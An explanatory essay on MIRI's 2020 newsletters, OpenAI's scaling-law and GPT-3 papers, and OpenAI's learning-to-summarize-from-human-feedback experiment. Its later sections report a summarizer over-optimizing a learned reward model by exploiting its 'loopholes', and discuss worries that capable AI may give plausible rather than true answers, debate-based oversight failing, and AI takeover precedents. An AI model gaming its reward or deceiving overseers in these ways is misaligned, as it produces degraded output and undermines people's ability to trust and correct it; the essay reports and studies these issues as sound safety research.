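# MIRI's 2020 newsletters and the AI developments of that year

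## What MIRI's newsletter reported in 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2020 it worked mainly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such AI with human values would be a separate problem, and the organization changed course. It took its present name in 2013.

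MIRI published a newsletter for every month of 2020. Its blog credits the issues from June on to Rob Bensinger, who joined in 2013 and whose job, according to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger* page, is to explain the institute's research and strategy to outsiders. Some of the newsletter's readers were supporters. An early issue (MIRI, 2013) opened with "Dear friends" and invited them to reply to the email. In November 2020, MIRI advised donors to start clicking at 4:59:59 a.m. Pacific time on Giving Tuesday, because Facebook's matching money might run out in two or three seconds. Most other items suit people who already follow alignment research.

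A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, so it can also generate text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many items concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

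### The format

A typical issue opened with MIRI's own news, followed by short linked items, many only a sentence long. Until June, the newsletter largely listed MIRI's work and other people's together. In July MIRI moved the outside items under the heading "News and links", which it kept for the rest of the year. The March issue is dated April 1 and the April issue May 1, so the month in an issue's title does not always match its date.

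In January and February, the newsletter included "Links from the research team", a feature MIRI then dropped, in which its researchers commented anonymously on posts, mostly from the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. The comments were franker than the newsletter's usual notices. One researcher discussed a critique of a scenario by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, in which human values gradually lose influence because AI serves some goals much better than others. The critic pointed out that today's most powerful tools already work far better on some problems than on others, yet the values they serve badly do not seem to have lost a massive amount of influence. The researcher found this persuasive but still thought the risk might be real. Another anonymous comment, in February, discussed John Wentworth's attempt to model agents without treating agency as a basic ingredient. The commenter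 was excited by the attempt but "not yet convinced" that it worked.

The MIRI papers and posts in the 2020 newsletters came only from the public part of the institute's research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) had reported that MIRI's research was "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, cautioned that the public part was unrepresentative of the whole.

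### Research and argument from outside

Language models took up little space in the newsletters. MIRI noted Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG in March and OpenAI's GPT-3, which was ten times as large, in June. In August it linked a collection of users' experiences with GPT-3 and a post by MIRI researcher Abram Demski on how "honest" the model is. The item most closely related to training compute came in July, when MIRI reported a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI that, for AI tasks with heavy recent investment, better algorithms had yielded more gains than more efficient hardware.

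The newsletters gave far more space to alignment research at other groups. In April MIRI quoted the main claims of *Zoom In*, a paper on the inner workings of neural networks by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that the basic unit of a network is the feature, which corresponds to a direction in a space with one axis for each neuron's output, and that weights connect features into circuits. They also argued that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. If so, what researchers learn from studying one network should help them understand others.

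The main item from outside MIRI in the July newsletter was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, by Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila. It reviews 29 directions for safety research, giving for each an analogy, examples of current work, and a discussion of how the research might lower or raise existential risk. In October MIRI linked an interview with Critch about ARCHES, and in December a post in which he compared research areas by their relevance to existential safety.

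The newsletter also covered debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The judge may be able to tell which side is right even without being able to work out the answer alone. The April issue linked a progress report on debate by Beth Barnes, Christiano and two co-authors. In December MIRI quoted Barnes on a setback, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem.

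A complicated argument resembles a tree, with the conclusion at the top and each claim resting on smaller claims below it. No judge can read the whole of a very large tree. Researchers had hoped that the debaters would direct the judge to the few branches where a mistake might lie, and that if the opponent found none, the judge could trust the rest. This fails when the tree contains a bad step that neither debater can locate, because the opponent cannot point to it and a false conclusion survives. Barnes worried that debaters may do no better than someone who picks branches at random. Random picking works if the argument is small enough for a single flaw to turn up, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong, but not if the argument has a thousand steps and one mistake can make it wrong.

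September's outside items included OpenAI's experiment in learning to summarize from human feedback, which MIRI printed with a long and approving comment by Yudkowsky.

MIRI highlighted two governance papers early in the year. In February it quoted Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They warned AI researchers against simply borrowing the rules of computer security. When someone reveals a software flaw, programmers can often patch it completely within weeks, and the patch may reach users automatically. Other discoveries are harder to defend against, such as research that helps people make a novel virus. If nobody can develop a vaccine, publishing that research does much less for the defenders. The question was clearly relevant to MIRI's own secrecy, though MIRI's fear, as Axios described it, was that open publication would speed progress toward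 an unchecked superintelligence.

The March issue included the Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits from a breakthrough such as AGI. The next outside item directly about AI governance came in December, when MIRI linked to a summary of AI governance grants made by Open Philanthropy, a large funder.

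MIRI's newsletter covered forecasting irregularly. In April, MIRI noted that DeepMind's game-playing system Agent57 seemed to have met a benchmark earlier than surveyed researchers had predicted. It linked to a thread of AI timelines on the forum LessWrong in September and to a forecasting tournament on the site Metaculus in December. The March issue included a piece by Daniel Kokotajlo of the research group AI Impacts that treated the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for AI takeover. The July issue included a piece by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind on what the COVID-19 pandemic implied for a world in which AI improves gradually.

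MIRI also covered skeptics. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, believed AGI was too far off to deserve much thought, and approved of Andrew Ng's comparison of AGI concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the March issue, MIRI disagreed but credited Etzioni for listing specific observations that would change his mind. The credit was fair, because the list meant that later events could count against his prediction.

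MIRI's newsletter mentioned books and longer introductions through much of the year. It linked a review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in February. In May it pointed out that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's new article on the ethics of AI discussed existential risk from AGI. It linked Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* in October. In November it noted a new edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with more on alignment, and a review of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

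### Money, organizations and people

The April issue announced the largest grant in MIRI's history, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy. MIRI first described the grant as a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In a later correction, MIRI wrote that Open Philanthropy had decided against the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money, so the amount stayed the same.

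In the same issue, MIRI reported $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). A month later it told readers that a new body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was taking over much of BERI's grantmaking. The new fund, working with the funders Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, gave MIRI $340,000 in the spring and $563,000 at the end of the year. According to Bourgon's year-end figures, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, which was more than two-thirds of the year's support, $903,000 from the new fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

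The newsletters had less news about people. Blake Jones, who had worked on the Solaris operating system and the Oracle database, joined MIRI's research team full-time in July after a study fellowship there. In December MIRI noted that Daniel Filan had launched the AI X-Risk Research Podcast (AXRP), with Critch among the first guests.

OpenAI (2020) announced the biggest staff change of the season on December 29, when it said that Dario Amodei, one of its vice presidents, was leaving. MIRI did not include the news in its January 2021 issue. It reported the departure in the February issue, which MIRI (2021) posted on March 2, and named Christiano and Olah among the others who had left. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

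### What the issues left out

The twelve 2020 issues on MIRI's website do not name Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk; Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might arrive; or OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. The June issue comes closest to the scaling laws paper, quoting the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that "the scaling curves still are not bending". The next two issues, published in early 2021, do not name the three works either. Searches turned up no emailed or forum copies of the 2020 issues, so this account relies on the website's text.

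Other newsletters did cover the first two. Rohin Shah started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018, and it had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. On April 1, 2020, the date on MIRI's March issue, Shah (2020), in *[AN #93]: The Precipice we’re standing at*, made Ord's book his highlight, with several paragraphs of summary and opinion. He welcomed Ord's willingness to put numbers on the risks, and wanted numbers from people who disagreed more strongly, such as MIRI's researchers. The Future of Life Institute also led with the book, which Kumar (2020), in *FLI March, 2020 Newsletter*, called "a new cornerstone text". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced the book and the Windfall Clause in the same quarterly update, but MIRI's March issue included only the Windfall Clause.

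Cotra posted her report to LessWrong on September 18 in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting key graphics on social media, because it might contain errors and did not yet reflect the institutional view of Open Philanthropy, her employer. Branwen's *December 2020 News* (2020) listed the report by title and author, without comment. MIRI's newsletter eventually covered the subject in its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), which linked Scott Alexander's essay on "biological anchors", Cotra's method of estimating training compute from quantities in biology.

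The 2020 issues don't explain why any of these items were left out, and little can be inferred from the omissions because the newsletters differ so much in format. Shah wrote every week and at length, and Branwen's December list had dozens of links, on subjects as far apart as genetics and typography. MIRI's March issue had only five items after its opening note on COVID-19.

### The December admission

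MIRI's most important news about itself came in the year's last issue, where Bensinger wrote that MIRI had made "less concrete progress than we expected" on the research directions it had described in 2018. It was scaling them back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. None of the eleven earlier issues had mentioned the slow progress. They had reported public work, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modeling agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be false.

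In the strategy update behind the announcement, executive director Nate Soares wrote more bluntly that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might come. MIRI had begun the work in 2017 and kept most of it private. The part that most excited Soares was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections.

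The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other groups' proposals, and they expected their next directions to differ from those popular elsewhere. Some staff on the project were leaving, while others were trying to rescue parts of it or had moved to new experiments. Soares could not say whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself.

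## GPT-3 and the scaling laws

MIRI's leaders had hoped to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI were testing what gradient descent could achieve with larger networks. Two OpenAI papers, published in January and May 2020, shaped much of what AI companies did afterward.

### What the scaling laws predict

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) measured how a language model's errors shrink as the model grows. The team trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

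The measure of error in the scaling laws was the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten.

When data and compute were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

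L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same amount at any model size. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.70. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters. The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, and about 1.6 for one of 175 billion. A loss of 1.6 means a typical probability of one in five for the right token.

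The loss also followed power laws in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and in training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered; changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Running a network forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if compute is fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text.

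*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The two are consistent once the error is split into a part due to the model's size and a part due to stopping its training early. In the paper's fit, longer training shrinks the second part very quickly, with an exponent of 0.76, so a much larger model needs only a little more training.

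The laws predict a model's average error, or loss, but not which abilities it will have or at what size it will acquire them. Most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with arithmetic, for example, so a model could learn to add without much change in its loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out themselves, comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing the particular inventions behind it. They also had no theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

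### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published in May, tested the trend on a much larger model, GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG. Its design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from the year before. The team trained eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from a crawl of the web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and the kind of Reddit-linked pages that Kaplan and colleagues had used.

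By the formula above, training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. This matches the 3,640 petaflop/s-days given in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their laws for compute and data would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and so had to fail by that point. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of the 10,000 petaflop/s-days they estimated.

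Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, in which the examples go into the prompt and the parameters stay as they are. Suppose the task is to restore words whose last letters have moved to the front. A prompt could look like this:

> owwind = window
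> engard = garden
> etmark =

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "market". On a test of this kind, GPT-3 got 3.7% of words right with only an instruction, 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred. The training text probably contained little like this artificial puzzle, which suggests that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt. For translation, however, GPT-3 must have learned the languages in training, so the examples can only have shown it what to do with them. Brown and colleagues left open how much of few-shot learning is learning a new task and how much is recognizing a familiar one.

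GPT-3's few-shot results varied widely from task to task:

| Task | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, best fine-tuned system |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | about 50%, the 13-billion-parameter model |
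| English exams for high school students (RACE-h) | 46.8% | 90.0%, best fine-tuned system |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50%, chance |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 2) | 34.0% | 33%, chance |

The two tasks on which GPT-3 scored near chance both involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might do badly on them because it reads only from left to right, while many fine-tuned models of the time could use the words on both sides of a gap. GPT-3 was much better at producing text. About 80 Americans who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

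OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. When OpenAI rescored GPT-3 on only the questions with no overlap, most results hardly changed, though the team marked two benchmarks as suspect. Memorization does not explain GPT-3's arithmetic results either. The team found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

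The arithmetic results also show that the scaling laws don't predict performance on particular tasks. The loss fell smoothly from one model size to the next, but the 13-billion-parameter model could add two-digit numbers only half the time, while GPT-3 could do it every time. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to predict benchmark scores by fitting a trend between them and loss, then using Kaplan's laws to project the loss of larger models. Branwen doubted forecasts of this sort. In the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's*, he argued that scores on particular tasks are "wildly jumpy", and that the loss curve looks smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate jumps.

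### How MIRI's readers heard about it

MIRI gave GPT-3 one item in June, among its "other updates", and most of it was a quotation from Branwen. He called GPT-3 "terrifying" because it was tiny compared with what was possible and trained as crudely as could be, yet it could already learn new tasks from a prompt. The item ended with his remark that the scaling curves were not bending. Brown and colleagues were a little more cautious. They had extended the trend to about a hundred times more compute and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law. Elsewhere in the paper they allowed that one could perhaps see a slight bend, but any bend was too small to affect Branwen's argument.

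By August people had tried GPT-3 themselves, and MIRI linked to Kaj Sotala's collection of their reports. Users had it write poetry, imitate a therapist and build web pages from plain English descriptions. One used it to expand a short technical tweet into an essay that the tweet's author mostly endorsed, while others tricked it into producing nonsense.

The same issue linked Abram Demski's question, *How "honest" is GPT-3?* (2020). It discusses a conversation in which Branwen asked GPT-3 for cat puns and then asked about them. Neither the puns nor GPT-3's explanations of them worked. Demski wanted to know whether the explanations had anything to do with how GPT-3 had produced the puns. GPT-3 might have no shared knowledge behind the two tasks, so that its explanations were mere imitation. It might be using the same poor grasp of puns for both, and so explaining them as honestly as it could.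 Or it might understand puns well and be imitating a person who explains them badly. Demski guessed that the first was true.

The question reflected Christiano's worry that a capable AI might use its knowledge to give plausible answers instead of true ones. Demski proposed training GPT-3 further on puns alone and checking whether its explanations improved too. If they did, the two tasks probably shared some knowledge, but that would not prove honesty, since a deceptive system would also draw on what it knew.

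Branwen replied the same day with a simpler test, asking GPT-3 to explain puns that other people had written, and reported that it "fails abysmally". He suspected the cause was that the model receives text as tokens, which hide the spelling and sound of words. Success would have suggested that making puns and explaining them are separate skills. The failure does not settle Demski's question, because it fits both mere imitation and a real lack of understanding.

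### Branwen's hypothesis and the doubts about it

Branwen's summary came from a longer piece that he first listed in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and has since expanded into *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they only need to train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on so many tasks. Branwen thought that some people at OpenAI believed this, and that DeepMind held a weaker view, that AGI would also need new algorithms, which researchers would have to find one by one.

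Branwen's argument for the strong form is about what a model has to learn to predict text. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Close to that level, the remaining errors are rare and involve difficult questions, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who was alive ten sentences ago can now be dead. Each error adds almost nothing to the average, but a model can only eliminate them by learning something about the world. Branwen thinks memorizing is not enough because the web contains too many sums, for example, for a network to store them all, and past a certain point learning to add is easier.

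Branwen admitted that he had never found this convincing before GPT-3. A perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a real network would ever get close. Training one might take more text than exists, or the network might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's success changed his mind. That is a fair reason to take the hypothesis more seriously, though we can't tell from one success how many more will follow.

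Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 because a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalled the consensus as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", after the title of one critique. He had answered in 2020 that the benchmarks missed GPT-3's new ability to pick up a task from a prompt. Doubters had a more specific argument about the LAMBADA benchmark, where one doubling of model size had recently added only 1.5 percentage points. Some researchers had concluded that adding hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues could reply that GPT-3 had beaten the LAMBADA record by 8 points with no examples and by 18 with them. Part of the 18-point gain came from the prompt, which made clear that the answer had to be a single word, but even that helped large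 models and hurt the smallest.

Gary Marcus, of the company Robust AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, denied that GPT-3 understood anything. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), their article in MIT Technology Review that August, said in its headline that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their questions. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives all 157 and counts 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. The failures show that GPT-3 was unreliable about everyday situations, but not how often it failed or whether a larger model would fail in the same way, the question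 Branwen cared about.

Defenders also replied that much depended on the prompt. One LessWrong user found that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsense questions when prompted to answer them with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense.

Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and he thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. Critics considered such sums absurd for a machine-learning experiment, but Branwen pointed out that governments and large companies routinely spend far more on other projects.

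Brown and colleagues themselves raised perhaps the most important doubt, that scaling up prediction alone would probably "hit limits". Predicting text treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of acting in the world. They suggested adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and other kinds of data, such as images. Branwen's essay is compatible with this view, since he expected models like GPT-3 to become parts of larger systems.

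### How the claims fared

Branwen was too pessimistic about GPT-3's influence. He thought it unlikely to change many organizations' plans, let alone start an arms race, and in late October 2020 he noted that nobody besides OpenAI had yet built a model larger than Turing-NLG. But several participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) expected few-shot learning to keep improving in models much larger than GPT-3. By early 2022 there were at least three larger models, including DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. In October 2025, Branwen added the answer "Roughly, yes" to his essay's question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race toward models a hundred times larger that learned from video and robotics as well as text.

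The advice to spend mostly on size was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Given ten times the compute, a lab should increase each by a factor of about 3.2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a factor of 5 for parameters and 2 for tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks.

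The usual rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had 1.7. By that rule, OpenAI would have done better to use the same compute to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, only the largest, GPT-3 itself, was trained on too little text by this standard.

Part of the disagreement came from how each team counted parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers the network can use, while the Chinchilla team included them. These are well under 1% of the total in GPT-3, but in one of the smallest networks Kaplan and colleagues trained, they outnumber the rest by about 16 to 1. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, and so exaggerates how fast the best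 model size grows with compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla paper, disputes the confidence intervals that paper reported for some of its estimates.

The correction left the main idea intact, since more compute still lowered the loss. But it made one of Branwen's old doubts more pressing, because a model ten times larger now needed ten times as much text, whereas the need for text had grown slowly under the 2020 advice. The correction also showed the risk of extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between settings.

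Some people remained skeptical of scaling after 2020. In November 2021, the blogger nostalgebraist predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the loss would keep falling, but that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning, that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of scaling. That prediction has failed. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

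Size alone does not explain those models' scores. Developers have since adopted all three of the additions that Brown and colleagues suggested. From 2024 on, they increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and found that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason on each question. Kaplan's laws cover neither gain, because they describe only the error in predicting text. The success of these models also does not show how far prediction alone would have gone.

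## OpenAI's experiment in learning to summarize from human feedback

Brown and colleagues had suggested giving language models goals learned from people. Another OpenAI team, led by Paul Christiano, was already trying this on a single task, summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2020) describes how the team trained models to write summaries that people liked. The team also deliberately took the training too far to see when it would stop helping.

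### The problem with imitation

Researchers usually built summarizers by training a language model to predict human-written summaries of texts, token by token. Such a model learns to write what a person would probably have written, which may not be good. Training rewards it as much for imitating a careless summary as a careful one, and may penalize an invented fact no more than a wrong synonym.

Researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When people compared two summaries from an imitation-trained model, ROUGE scores matched their preference about 57% of the time. For summaries from the models OpenAI had improved, the match rate was about 50%, no better than chance.

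The team worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

### Comparisons, reward model, training

In an earlier OpenAI project, the people judging summaries often gave high ratings to ones the researchers thought were average. This time, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and kept in close touch with them. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, the contractors wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. In one check they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so many of the choices must have been close. The published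 dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. It takes a post x and a summary y and gives a score, r(x, y). If labelers preferred summary y₁ to summary y₂, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people will prefer y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training reduces the average loss by raising the scores of preferred summaries and lowering those of rejected ones.

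Next, the team trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning. It started as an imitation-trained model, wrote summaries and received a reward for each:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original, imitation-trained model gave it. The second term penalizes summaries the original model would have been unlikely to write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original and is zero if the two are identical. The final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer had a KL divergence of 14, which means its typical summary was about a million times likelier under the new model than under the original.

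The penalty keeps the summarizer from writing nearly the same summary every time. It also keeps the summaries similar to the ones the reward model learned people's preferences from.

### Results

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer, which labelers tended to like. Adjusted for length, the figure was about 65%.

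The team then tried the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without training them on any news summaries. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
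| 6.7-billion model imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion model with human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model came close to the models trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. But the human-written summaries were a weak benchmark. They were the news sites' "highlights", often written for readers who had seen the headline, and some contained facts missing from the article. Copying an article's first three sentences beat everything else.

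### Pushing too far

A reward model approximates what people like, based on a limited set of examples. To test how far they could rely on it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model, using different values of β. A lower β weakens the penalty, so the summarizer can diverge further to get a high score. The KL divergence was 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05, and the most extreme summarizer reached about 250. Labelers then compared the summaries with the human-written ones.

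At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. Later, they liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising, which is known as over-optimization. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

The most extreme summarizer began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries followed almost the same pattern, including the misspellings, and most ended in a vulgar demand for change and a plea for help, but they still conveyed the gist of the posts.

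Tests on ordinary summaries showed little sign of this. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored an original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 93% of the time. But it was biased toward requests for advice. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to a summary raised its score about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people ask for advice, so the pleas for help in the extreme summaries may be a stronger form of the same bias.

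When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when it used the reward models to choose.

### Yudkowsky and the 99th percentile

Yudkowsky's comment in MIRI's September issue called the work "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems", which he said was very rare. He was impressed by its measurement of how hard one could optimize a learned reward before the results got worse. He connected the answer to quantilization, an idea Jessica Taylor had while she was a MIRI researcher.

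A quantilizer ranks the actions in some ordinary distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top few percent rather than looking for the best one. Ryan Carey pointed out in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that plain imitation is the case where it picks from the whole distribution.

Suppose the imitation-trained model writes 100 summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On average, that summary will score at about the 99th percentile of what the model might write. If one in a million of the model's summaries is disastrous in a way that the reward model misses, or even rewards, the chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most 1 in 10,000, so the chance of picking a disastrous one is no higher. Taylor proved the equivalent for quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from choosing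 at random from the top 1% is at most 100 times the expected harm from choosing from the ordinary distribution, however harm is measured.

A summarizer trained to score far higher than any of the 100 summaries isn't limited to what is in the sample. Some of the extra score may come from better summaries, but some will come from errors in the reward model, which Yudkowsky called "loopholes", and searching for ever higher scores will turn up more of them. One would have to pick the best of about 10¹⁰⁹ summaries to get as far from the original model as the most extreme trained summarizer did.

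The 99th percentile is a result for one reward model on one task, and there's no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. Matching the score of a 99th-percentile summary also doesn't bring Taylor's guarantee, which depends on choosing among ordinary outputs. Picking the best of 100 gives a KL divergence of about 3.6. The final 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer had a KL divergence of 18, the same as picking the best of about 180 million.

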